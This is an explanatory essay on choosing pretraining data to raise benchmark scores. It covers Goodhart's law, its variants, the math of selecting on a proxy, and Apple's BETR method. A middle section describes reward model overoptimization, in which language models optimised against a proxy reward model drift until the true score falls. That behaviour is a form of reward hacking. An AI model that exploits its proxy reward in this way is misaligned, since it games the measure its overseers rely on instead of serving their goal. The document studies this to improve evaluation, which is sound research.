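# Selecting Training Data to Raise Benchmark Scores: When the Benchmark Stops Measuring Broad Capability

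## What it means to let a benchmark choose the training data

Benchmark-targeted data selection means choosing a machine-learning model's training data to raise its score on particular benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Few people need a model to answer exactly those questions. The score is meant to indicate broad capability, which is performance over the wide range of tasks that people may bring to a model, most of which no benchmark contains. A high score is good evidence of broad capability only as long as the two rise together, and choosing data to raise the score can weaken that relationship.

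### Pretraining and filtering

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text before it. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building such a model. The developer has the model predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and keeps adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. The model learns the facts and skills that help it predict the text, without anyone specifying them, so a developer who changes the text changes the model's abilities.

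Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The smaller models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) were trained on up to 5.9 trillion. Much of this text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues extracted the text of everything in Common Crawl from before 2023 and got 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, about ten times the amount used to pretrain Beam.

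They then discarded nearly all of it. Simple rules about language, web address, page length and repeated phrases left 19.9% of the documents. Removing duplicates cut the share to 13.7%, and a final quality filter cut it to 1.4%, or fewer than three billion of the original 200 billion documents.

One reason for such strict selection is that a crawl is full of spam, fragments and copies, and a model trained on the same text many times tends to memorise it. The other is that a fixed computing budget limits how much text a model can be trained on, so every poor page takes the place of a better one. Li and colleagues estimate the computation for a training run as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so doubling the text doubles the computation. By their figures, a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes 3,700 hours on an H100 (a processor for AI training)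 to train on 138 billion tokens, and 7,300 hours to train on 276 billion.

The rules at the start of the process accept or reject each page, whereas the quality filter at the end ranks pages. A scoring function *s* assigns each document *d* a number *s*(*d*) between 0 and 1, and the developer trains on the highest-scoring documents, up to a chosen share of the pool called the filtering rate. At a rate of 10%, a pool of one trillion tokens yields 100 billion; at a stricter rate of 3%, it yields 30 billion. Because the scorer must process billions of pages, it is usually a small classifier that takes little compute to run. Li and colleagues trained theirs on text they had picked as good and on ordinary web pages, so a new page's score estimates how much it resembles the good text.

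Someone therefore has to define "good." *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, argues that quality depends on the task. A mathematical proof, a poem and a news article can't sensibly be ranked against each other until someone has said what the text is for. Benchmarks are a convenient way to specify that purpose because they produce a score, so tests designed to evaluate finished models end up being used to choose training data.

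### One exam, three uses

In a hypothetical example, a team has a pool of ten million web pages but can train on only one million. It also has a school science exam with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half are practice questions, which the team may use as it likes. Only the other half, the test questions, count toward the score.

Suppose first that the team uses the exam as a final measure. It removes spam and duplicates, picks a million of the remaining pages at random, trains the model on them, and then gives it the exam once. The model gets 52% right. The score may affect whether the team publishes the model or where it ranks on a leaderboard, but it can't affect which pages the team picked, because training is over.

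Now suppose the team uses the exam for feedback during development. It writes three candidate filters: one favours long pages, another favours pages that look like encyclopedia articles, and the third favours pages where one person asks a question and another explains the answer. The team trains a small model on the output of each filter and gives all three models the exam. The model trained on explanations scores highest, so the team adopts that filter, tries some variations, and trains the full-size model on the pages the best variation keeps. The full-size model scores 56%. The filter contains no exam questions, but the team chose and refined it using exam scores.

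This loop is ordinary practice. Li and colleagues turned it into a public testbed, in which a participant filters the pool, trains a model by a fixed recipe and evaluates it on 53 tasks. They ran 416 baseline experiments. Small models make that many experiments practical, and their results are a fair guide to those of larger models. Across ten data sets, scores at 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.885 with scores at 6.9 billion. Ettinger and colleagues built a collection of benchmark suites to support decisions during development. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, so the team grouped related tasks, devised substitute metrics, and enlarged or dropped the noisiest tests.

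Finally, the team can use the exam as a target. They set each page's score *s*(*d*) to its similarity to the practice questions and keep the top 10% of the pool. ThisSelection keeps revision notes, quiz sites and explanations of photosynthesis, and leaves out most of the recipes, court judgments and short stories. The model now gets 61% of the test questions right.

The Apple paper's distinction between explicit and implicit targeting fits the last two cases. Targeting is explicit when the selection rule itself uses benchmark examples or scores, as when the practice questions are used to rank the pages. It is implicit when people revise the rule after seeing benchmark results, as the team did in choosing among its three filters. In the paper's view, every method of data selection has a target, and the custom of developing methods by testing them on standard benchmarks only hides it. That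 seems right, though implicit targeting comes in degrees. An exam can have little influence on the data when a team chooses among three filters, but much more when it chooses among several hundred. Implicit targeting is also harder to detect afterwards. An outsider who read the team's filter for explanations would see a reasonable preference for clear writing and nothing to suggest that a science exam had influenced the choice.

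### Goodhart's law

The worry about using a measure in this way comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to target the quantity of money instead. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and called this Goodhart's law.

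A first-person account, apparently Goodhart's own, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The observation was that monetary relationships seemed to break down worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets, although the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed such relationships anyway.

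The version most people know is later and broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it from Goodhart through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. Strathern used this wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of audits in British universities.

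Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it obscures what goes wrong. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that it replaces "statistical regularity" with "measure". A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the thermometer reading stays accurate. The number of smallpox infections remained an excellent measure for people trying to eliminate smallpox. On this reading, the law is about proxies, quantities that someone pursues in place of a goal that is hard to observe, and the relationship between the proxy and the goal collapses.

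The science exam score of 61% supports two claims. The first is that the model answers about 61% of such questions correctly, which remains true even if its developers selected the training data to raise the score. The second is that the model is probably also better at other things than a model that scores 52%. This second claim is a statistical regularity in Goodhart's sense. It holds among models whose developers chose data without regard to the exam, because whatever improves one ability in those models (more parameters, more text, cleaner text) generally improves the others too. When developers choose data to raise the exam score, the score becomes weaker evidence of other abilities, which is what "ceases to be a good measure" means for a benchmark.

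Suppose the team also has a test of reading contracts, which played no part in any of its choices. The invented results might look like this:

| Use of the science exam | Pages that enter training | Science exam | Contract reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final measure | Random pages after cleaning | 52% | 40% |
| Feedback | Output of the best filter tried | 56% | 41% |
| Target | Top 10% by similarity to practice questions | 61% | 37% |

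Judging by science scores alone, you would guess correctly which of the first two models reads contracts better, but you would guess wrong about the model with 61%. In this example, the science exam is the target suite, the benchmarks that the selection is supposed to improve. The contract test is the held-out suite, the benchmarks that had no part in the selection and serve only to check it. A rank reversal occurs when the method that leads on the target suite falls behind its rivals on the held-out suite. The Apple researchers observed one in real models and cite Goodhart's law to explain it.

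In the invented example, revision notes might instead have taught careful reading, and the contract score could have risen to 44%. The team can't know in advance how targeting one benchmark will affect other skills, so it relies on the held-out suite to find out. That suite can fail in two ways. Its tasks may be too close to the target. Scores on a second science exam, for example, would rise along with the first and reveal little about contracts. Or the team may adjust the filter because it dislikes the held-out results. The contract test then becomes an implicit target too, and the team needs a new one.

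### Targeting without seeing the test

Targeting differs from contamination, though the two are easy to confuse. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *C$^2$LEVA* (2024), a work on preventing contamination, considers both deliberate and accidental training on test data. The team in the invented example did neither. It ranked pages by their similarity to the practice questions, and the model could reach 61% without being trained on any test questions.

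Most benchmarks are divided into practice material, called the "train split", and test material, called the "test split". Researchers generally accept training on the first but not the second. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts training on the test split as contamination, whether it happens in pretraining or in fine-tuning (a later, shorter round of training on examples of a task). It does not count fine-tuning on the train split or further pretraining on other text from the same domain. The kind of targeting in the example is therefore permitted.

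The two problems also call for different checks. A contaminated model may be reciting memorized answers, in which case its score overstates its ability even at the benchmark's own tasks. Fresh questions of the same kind will show this, so *C$^2$LEVA* recommends renewing test data after a leak. The team's targeted model has learned school science, so it would score about 61% again on fresh science questions. Only other kinds of tasks can show where the selection made the model worse.

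Some evidence suggests that the gains from targeting do not depend on leaked answers. When the Apple researchers ranked web pages by similarity to the training splits of ten benchmarks, their model averaged 62.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 62.4% when they ranked pages by similarity to the test questions. Removing pages that overlapped with the test sets lowered the average by 0.2 points.

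A search for pages that resemble benchmark questions is also likely to find pages that contain the questions themselves. Developers guard against this by looking for runs of words that a page shares with a test item, and Li and colleagues ask participants in their testbed to report such overlaps. This method misses paraphrased questions, so the Apple researchers did not apply it to one of their two data pools, which includes 1.9 trillion tokens of web text reworded by a language model.

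## When pursuing a proxy stops serving the goal

A developer who selects data for a benchmark may improve the model's other abilities along with the score, leave them unchanged, or damage them. The outcome depends on how benchmark value and general value are related in the available data, and on how strictly the developer selects. Most of the theory concerns proxies in general, so applying it to training data requires specifying what the developer is choosing among. A developer who uses a filter to rank pages is choosing among documents, while one who compares filters by the benchmark scores of the resulting models is choosing among whole datasets. This matters because a good document may add little to a dataset that already has thousands like it.

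### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* mechanism, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. Options with a very high proxy value tend to have a high goal value, but noise has usually raised their proxy value too, so they turn out worse than the proxy suggested. For example, if a filter for clear explanations scores pages partly by their vocabulary, its top pages include excellent explanations and also mediocre ones that happen to repeat the right words. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because no practical proxy is exact. It is also the mildest form, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest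 to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high proxy value. The paper illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

The *extremal* mechanism occurs when selection reaches datasets unlike any observed before, and the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds for them. Suppose a team raises the share of question-and-answer pages from 1% to 5% and then to 10%, and finds that the model gets better at both the science exam and the contract test. It extrapolates and builds a dataset with 90% question-and-answer pages. The science score rises again, but the model has had almost no long documents to learn from and can't follow a contract. The team had little evidence of this from its earlier experiments, because it may have fitted a straight line to the bottom of a curve, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point.

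Both of these mechanisms can arise when someone picks from existing options, but the *causal* mechanism requires an intervention. Suppose public datasets with many multiple-choice quizzes produce models that do better on all sorts of tests, because the teams that clean their data most carefully also tend to keep the educational sites where quizzes appear. Another team sees the pattern and adds a million quizzes to a badly cleaned dataset. The model learns the quiz format and its exam score rises, but nothing else improves because the dataset still lacks the careful cleaning that explained the good results. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example from schools, where teaching general test-taking skills is likely to make scores on two different tests less correlated.

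The *adversarial* mechanism involves a second party with its own aims. Suppose a developer buys documents and pays for each one that its filter accepts. Suppliers work out which phrases raise the filter's score and mass-produce pages full of them. The filter becomes less useful as more suppliers learn how it works. Economists call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

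### Proxy, goal and discrepancy

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Write

*M* = *G* + ξ,

where *G* is the goal, *M* the proxy, and ξ the discrepancy, the part of the proxy's value that does not come from the goal. For a document, let *G* be its general value, meaning what it contributes to broad capability, and let *M* be its value to the benchmark. A page that drills the exam format has a positive ξ. A novel that teaches many things the exam never asks about has a negative one. Selection keeps the documents with *M* above some threshold *m*, and the quantity of interest is the average of *G* among them, E[*G* | *M* > *m*].

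Suppose *G* and *M* are normally distributed across the pool with a correlation of 0.5, and both are measured in standard deviations from their means. The best estimate of a document's general value is then half its benchmark value. If a filter keeps the fraction *f* of documents with the highest *M*, their average *M* is φ(*z*)/*f*, where *z* is the cut-off and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve there. For *f* = 10%, *z* is 1.28 and φ(*z*) is 0.1755, so the average *M* is 1.75 and the average *G* is 0.88.

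| Share of documents kept | Average benchmark value | Average general value | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 1.13 | 0.20 |

The correlation falls because the kept documents all have similar benchmark values, so most of the remaining variation in general value is unrelated to the benchmark. Every tightening of the filter still raised the average general value, although a developer who examined only the top 3% might conclude that the proxy had nearly stopped working.

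For normal distributions and a high threshold, Majka and El-Mhamdi give a formula that also covers the case where the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other. With *a* = Var(*G*), *b* = Var(ξ) and *c* = Cov(*G*, ξ),

E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The denominator is the variance of *M*, which is always positive, so selection helps only when the numerator, the covariance of *G* and *M*, is also positive. The table above uses *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0, which gives a slope of 0.25. If instead *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so each extra point of benchmark value comes with a quarter of a point less general value. Keeping the top 10% of documents would then leave their average general value 0.62 standard deviations below that of the pool. This could happen if the pages that helped most with the exam were bare lists of answers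 that taught little else. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which rules out a negative slope.

In this example, though, the proxy was bad from the start. *G* and *M* have a correlation of −0.35 across the whole pool, so even mild selection does harm, and excessive strictness was not the developer's mistake. If the distributions are normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal remains worth pursuing at any strictness.

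Other distributions can produce a real reversal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens as the share of options kept shrinks towards zero. They call the effect weak when the correlation between proxy and goal among the kept options drops to about zero, and strong when it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the outcomes mainly by the average value of the goal, and add a benign case:

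| Outcome | Correlation among the options kept | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

The example with a correlation of 0.5 is benign. Other cases depend mostly on the tails of the distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. Values five standard deviations above the mean almost never occur in a normal distribution, which has light tails, but they occur regularly in a power law, which has heavy tails. A page that reproduces hundreds of exam questions would have an extreme value of ξ.

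El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed a case in which the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy between proxy and goal is independent of the goal and follows a power law. As the selection threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected documents first rises, then falls, eventually returning to what it would be without selection. At a very high threshold, only documents with an enormous discrepancy are selected, and a document with a goal value of 0 is almost exactly as likely to be selected as one with a value of 1. If the discrepancy instead has a lighter, exponential tail, the average goal value rises and then levels off. If both quantities follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, extreme proxy values come mostly from the goal, and the proxy works better as selection becomes stricter.

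When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selecting documents by a threshold can waste effort but can't leave the average goal below that of the whole pool, because a document with a higher *G* always has at least as good a chance of passing. The average can fall below the pool's only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which large discrepancies occur with small goal values, and the average goal falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, although the independent cases would suggest the opposite. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the average goal falls without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. These examples prove that such outcomes are possible, but don't show how often they occur in real data.

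*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that the strong outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because an incomplete objective leaves many directions in which the discrepancy can grow. It also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is more convincing than the first, because not knowing the tails of ξ is no evidence that they are heavy. In data selection, the proxy is a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%, so results about unbounded tails apply only loosely. Developers can also partly measure the goal with held-out tests, and can train small models on data selected at several levels of strictness to see roughly where performance on those tests begins to fall.

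### Skills that compete for one budget

The calculations for documents assume that each document has a fixed value, regardless of what else is in the dataset. In practice, a model may learn a great deal from the first clear explanation of photosynthesis and almost nothing from the ten-thousandth. Because the training run has a limited number of tokens, the ten-thousandth explanation also takes the place of something else. A dataset can therefore be poor even if every document in it has above-average general value.

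*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this kind of constraint. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources make it impossible to increase all of them indefinitely, and an AI system's objective includes only some of them. One example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and community well-being. When the system optimises only the first two, total value rises for a while, then falls below its starting point.

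They proved that if such a process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. This happens because as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the system can take resources from it and use them to raise one that the objective includes. For data selection, the option is a whole dataset, the attributes are the skills of the model trained on it, and the limited resource is the token budget.

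Suppose a budget of 100 units of data is split between two skills, A and B. A model trained on *x* units for a skill reaches a level of √*x*, so doubling that level takes four times the data. The benchmark measures only A, while broad capability is the sum of the two levels.

| Dataset | Units for A | Units for B | Useless units | Benchmark (A) | Broad capability (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
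| Unfiltered | 20 | 20 | 60 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Mostly A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Only A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The benchmark score rises at every step. Broad capability also rises as long as useful data replace useless data. Once the useless data are gone, adding data for A means removing data for B, and the loss in B steadily grows relative to the gain in A. When the dataset has 90 units for A and 10 for B, moving one more unit from B to A raises A by 0.05 and lowers B by 0.16.

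The last dataset gives a narrower model than the even split, but still a broader one than the unfiltered data, with a total of 10 against 8.9. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimisation is certain to end badly only if a neglected attribute can fall far enough, and here skill B can't fall below zero. If the benchmark leaves out more skills, selecting for it can be worse than not filtering. With four skills, ten units of unfiltered data for each and 60 useless units, the total starts at 12.6. An even split raises it to 20, but devoting the whole dataset to the one measured skill lowers it to 10.

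The example also assumes that each unit of data teaches one skill, but a good explanation of photosynthesis teaches vocabulary and reasoning as well as biology. If every unit for one skill counted as half a unit for the other, the even split of two skills would give a total of 17.3 and the dataset with only A would give 17.1, so targeting the benchmark would barely lower the total. A central empirical question is therefore how much the data selected for a benchmark also help with other tasks, and the answer can differ between benchmarks.

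Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first holds the neglected attributes constant while optimising the rest, which for a dataset could mean reserving a fixed share of tokens for material the benchmark doesn't test. The second revises the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most then, which a data team could do by changing its target suite between rounds. Their guarantee for the second remedy holds only if each round changes little and wastes no resources.

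### The same pattern in filtered text

An early experiment on text filters found a similar rise and fall. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, used a classifier that favoured pages resembling OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The mildest filter discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. Gao used more raw text for the stricter filters to keep every dataset at 40 gigabytes, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Average accuracy on 13 tasks improved as the filter became stricter, then declined. Because the datasets were the same size, a shortage of text can't explain the decline.

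Gao attributed it to the regressional mechanism. That explanation is probably incomplete, because normally distributed noise alone makes selection less productive without reversing its gains, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) pointed out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A second experiment in the 2021 paper suggests that the filter was removing whole kinds of text that did not resemble its model of quality, which fits the fixed-budget account. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. The drop in book-like text came before the model got worse at predicting the last word of fiction passages, and the drop in medical text came before it got worse at answering questions about medical research.

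Filtering still helped in many settings. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that quality filters improved question answering in every domain tested except books. Average performance peaked and then declined as the filter became stricter, but it stayed above the level reached with unfiltered data. A single quality score did not predict which domains would gain most. Academic and biomedical text ranked among the lowest in quality on the paper's measures, yet filtering improved question answering most in those fields.

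How strict a filter should be also depends on how much computation the developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. They trained models of many sizes for many passes over each dataset. The unfiltered sample did worst when computation was limited, but with enough computation it beat all five filtered versions for models of 330 million parameters and above. A developer with enough computation to train on everything gains little by removing weaker data to train more on the rest, and every filter removes something a large model can learn from.

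Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering the 240-trillion-token pool assembled by Li and colleagues could stop helping at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the 6*ND* formula, this is roughly 8,000 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, so available computation is still a constraint for the largest pools. They mainly measured how well a model predicts three collections of text. They cite Saada and colleagues, who found that a quality classifier could raise benchmark scores without improving the prediction of supposedly high-quality text, so a filter can help by one measure and not by the other.

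*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) models an imperfect judge that selects training examples by their difficulty and correctness. Its formulas for test error show that whether the selected examples beat the full dataset depends on how much data there is and how good it is. Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, agreed with the predictions.

### Overoptimising a reward model

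The closest measurements of a goal rising and then falling as developers pursue a proxy come from a later stage of training. To make a language model more helpful, developers often collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences. They then optimise the language model's answers using the reward model's score instead of people's judgements. The score is the proxy, and human preference is the goal. This process selects among answers in the same way that a filter selects among documents.

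Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised answers against the proxies using either best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, they checked the results with the gold model.

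They measured how far each method had moved the answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

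where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The best-of-*n* curve rises to a peak at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Reward models with more parameters, or with more comparisons to learn from, allowed the gold score to reach a higher peak.

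"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the shortfall in the initial slope to regressional noise and the β term mostly to the extremal mechanism. As optimisation continues, the answers look less like those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

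Some methods train the language model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence for overoptimisation is stronger than the evidence for any one formula.

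Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln *P*, *K*), where *P* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted divergence. Until *K* reaches about ln *P*, the gain grows with √*K*, which explains the early part of the earlier curves. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √ln *P* accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, though a plain logarithm did almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Extra comparisons help slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln *P* by only 40%.

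A data filter can be measured in the same units. Keeping a fraction *f* of the pool makes each surviving document 1/*f* times as likely as before, so the divergence from the original pool is ln(1/*f*). This is 1.2 nats for a filter that keeps 30%, 2.3 for 10% and 3.5 for 3%. The final quality filter in Li and colleagues' pipeline kept about a tenth of the documents that reached it, a divergence of about 2.3 nats.

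Filtering documents is only analogous to optimising answers, so these numbers don't determine where the filter falls on the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The gold score is an average over answers, whereas broad capability comes from training on all the documents together. Even for answers, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare methods.

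One result does carry over to averages over documents. An argument that Aouad and colleagues use shows that a divergence of *K* can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. For a filter that keeps 10% of documents, the limit is 2.15 standard deviations. A perfect ranking by general value would raise the average by 1.75, and the ranking with a correlation of 0.5 raises it by 0.88. Keeping 1% of documents instead of 10% doubles the divergence but raises the limit by only 41%, so even a perfect filter has diminishing returns.

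### A noisy test and a narrow test

A developer who pursues a benchmark score can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The benchmark may be noisy, because it has a limited number of questions and models trained on some datasets will do well on them by luck. It may also be narrow, covering too little of what people want from the model.

Noise matters when a team chooses among datasets by their scores. In the example of the science exam with 1,000 test questions, suppose that all the candidate filters are equally good, so that a model trained on data from any of them would get 56% right on an endless supply of similar questions. A score on 1,000 questions typically misses that true figure by about 1.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of three filters would score about 1.3 points too high on average, and the best of 400 between 4 and 5 points too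 high. The real excess would be smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. The remedy is a larger test, or fresh questions of the same kind for the final measurement. In practice, how much repeated use of a validation set inflates scores depends on how the team, or an AI agent, uses the feedback.

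A science exam with a million questions would still be narrow. Narrowness explains the targeted model's weak contract score in the invented example, and it affects both filters that rank documents and teams that compare datasets. Ranking documents by similarity to practice questions shows the effect of narrowness mostly on its own, because the ranking doesn't use the test questions and so can't be influenced by chance in which questions the test includes.

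Maier and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows, while misspecification is a mismatch between the objective and what the developer wanted, and more of the same data won't reduce it. They add that a sample also acts as misspecification when it omits some kinds of input entirely. For example, a science exam might contain no questions on genetics. Drawing more questions from the whole of school science would fix this, but until then, tuning a filter on the exam does nothing to make it keep pages about genes.

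## Selecting web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a July 2025 paper by Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple, describes a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, which applies the approach from the science-exam example to real web pages. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, trained language models on the top-ranked pages, and tested the models on the targeted benchmarks and many others. Because the method targets benchmarks explicitly, its side effects are easier to measure than those of a filter that people refined by trial and error.

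### From questions to a filter

The main target was a suite of ten benchmarks that the paper calls Core. MMLU is one of them. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions, while TriviaQA and WebQuestions contain factual questions. PIQA tests physical common sense, such as which of two ways to do a household job would work. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, in Lambada it supplies the last word of a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The researchers took an equal number of examples from each benchmark's training split, more than 14,000 in all. Lambada has no training split, so they set aside a third of its test questions for targeting and scored models on the rest.

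The first step uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, giving 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Mizrahi and colleagues embedded each benchmark question together with its answer and, where the benchmark supplies one, an explanation. Comparing thousands of questions with billions of pages would take too much computation, so they embedded a sample of 10 million pages, less than 0.1% of the pool.

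Next, for each benchmark example, they sorted the 10 million pages from most to least similar. Page *j*'s place in the list for example *i* is its rank, *r*ᵢⱼ. A page's score depends only on its best rank in any list, the minimum of *r*ᵢⱼ over all *i*. For example, if a page about unblocking a sink ranks 150th for one PIQA question and in the millions for every other example, while an encyclopedia article ranks about 50,000th for all of them, the sink page scores higher, even though the article has a better average rank.

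A page reached the top 10% of the sample only if it ranked in the first 200 places (the top 0.002%) of at least one list. Even the highest-ranked pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the question they matched best. The method therefore mostly found pages on related subjects, and few that closely resembled the questions.

The last step extends the ranking from the sample to the whole pool. The researchers trained a fastText classifier, a small, fast program that scores a text by its words and word pairs, to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest. They ran it on every page and kept the highest-scoring pages, up to 10% of the pool's tokens. The classifier was right about 75% of the time, so the final dataset follows the original ranking only loosely.

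Some of these choices had a large effect on Core scores. The researchers tested them by training models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. Without filtering, these models averaged 56.0% on Core. Scoring pages by their best rank raised the average to 62.2%, but scoring them by their average closeness to all the examples raised it to only 58.2%. Merging all the examples into a single average vector gave 58.3%. Pages seem to help much more when they closely match a particular question than when they resemble the benchmarks in general.

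A simpler design trains the classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. That classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but the resulting model scored 59.7%. Benchmark questions look so unlike ordinary pages that a classifier can separate them without learning which pages are useful, and Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that it learns better features from the harder task. Replacing fastText with a 302-million-parameter language model raised the classifier's accuracy from 75.4% to 82.4% but lowered the Core average slightly, to 61.6%. The researchers have no explanation for this drop.

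### The gain on the targeted benchmarks

The researchers used two pools of web text, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. DCLM-RefinedWeb is a lightly cleaned version of Common Crawl with 24 trillion tokens, which Li and colleagues prepared for their testbed. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, including the reworded text mentioned earlier. On both pools, the researchers compared BETR against no filtering and against DCLM-Baseline, the quality filter that Li and colleagues built from examples of good explanations and instructions. On Nemotron-CC, they also compared BETR against Nemotron-CC HQ, its high-quality subset.

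A filter that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a comparison at one size can mislead. For each of 11 datasets the researchers therefore trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion tokens, for a total of more than 500. They could not compare the datasets by training loss, because a model predicts easy text well whether or not the text is useful. Instead they measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to the benchmark questions, and fitted

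*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

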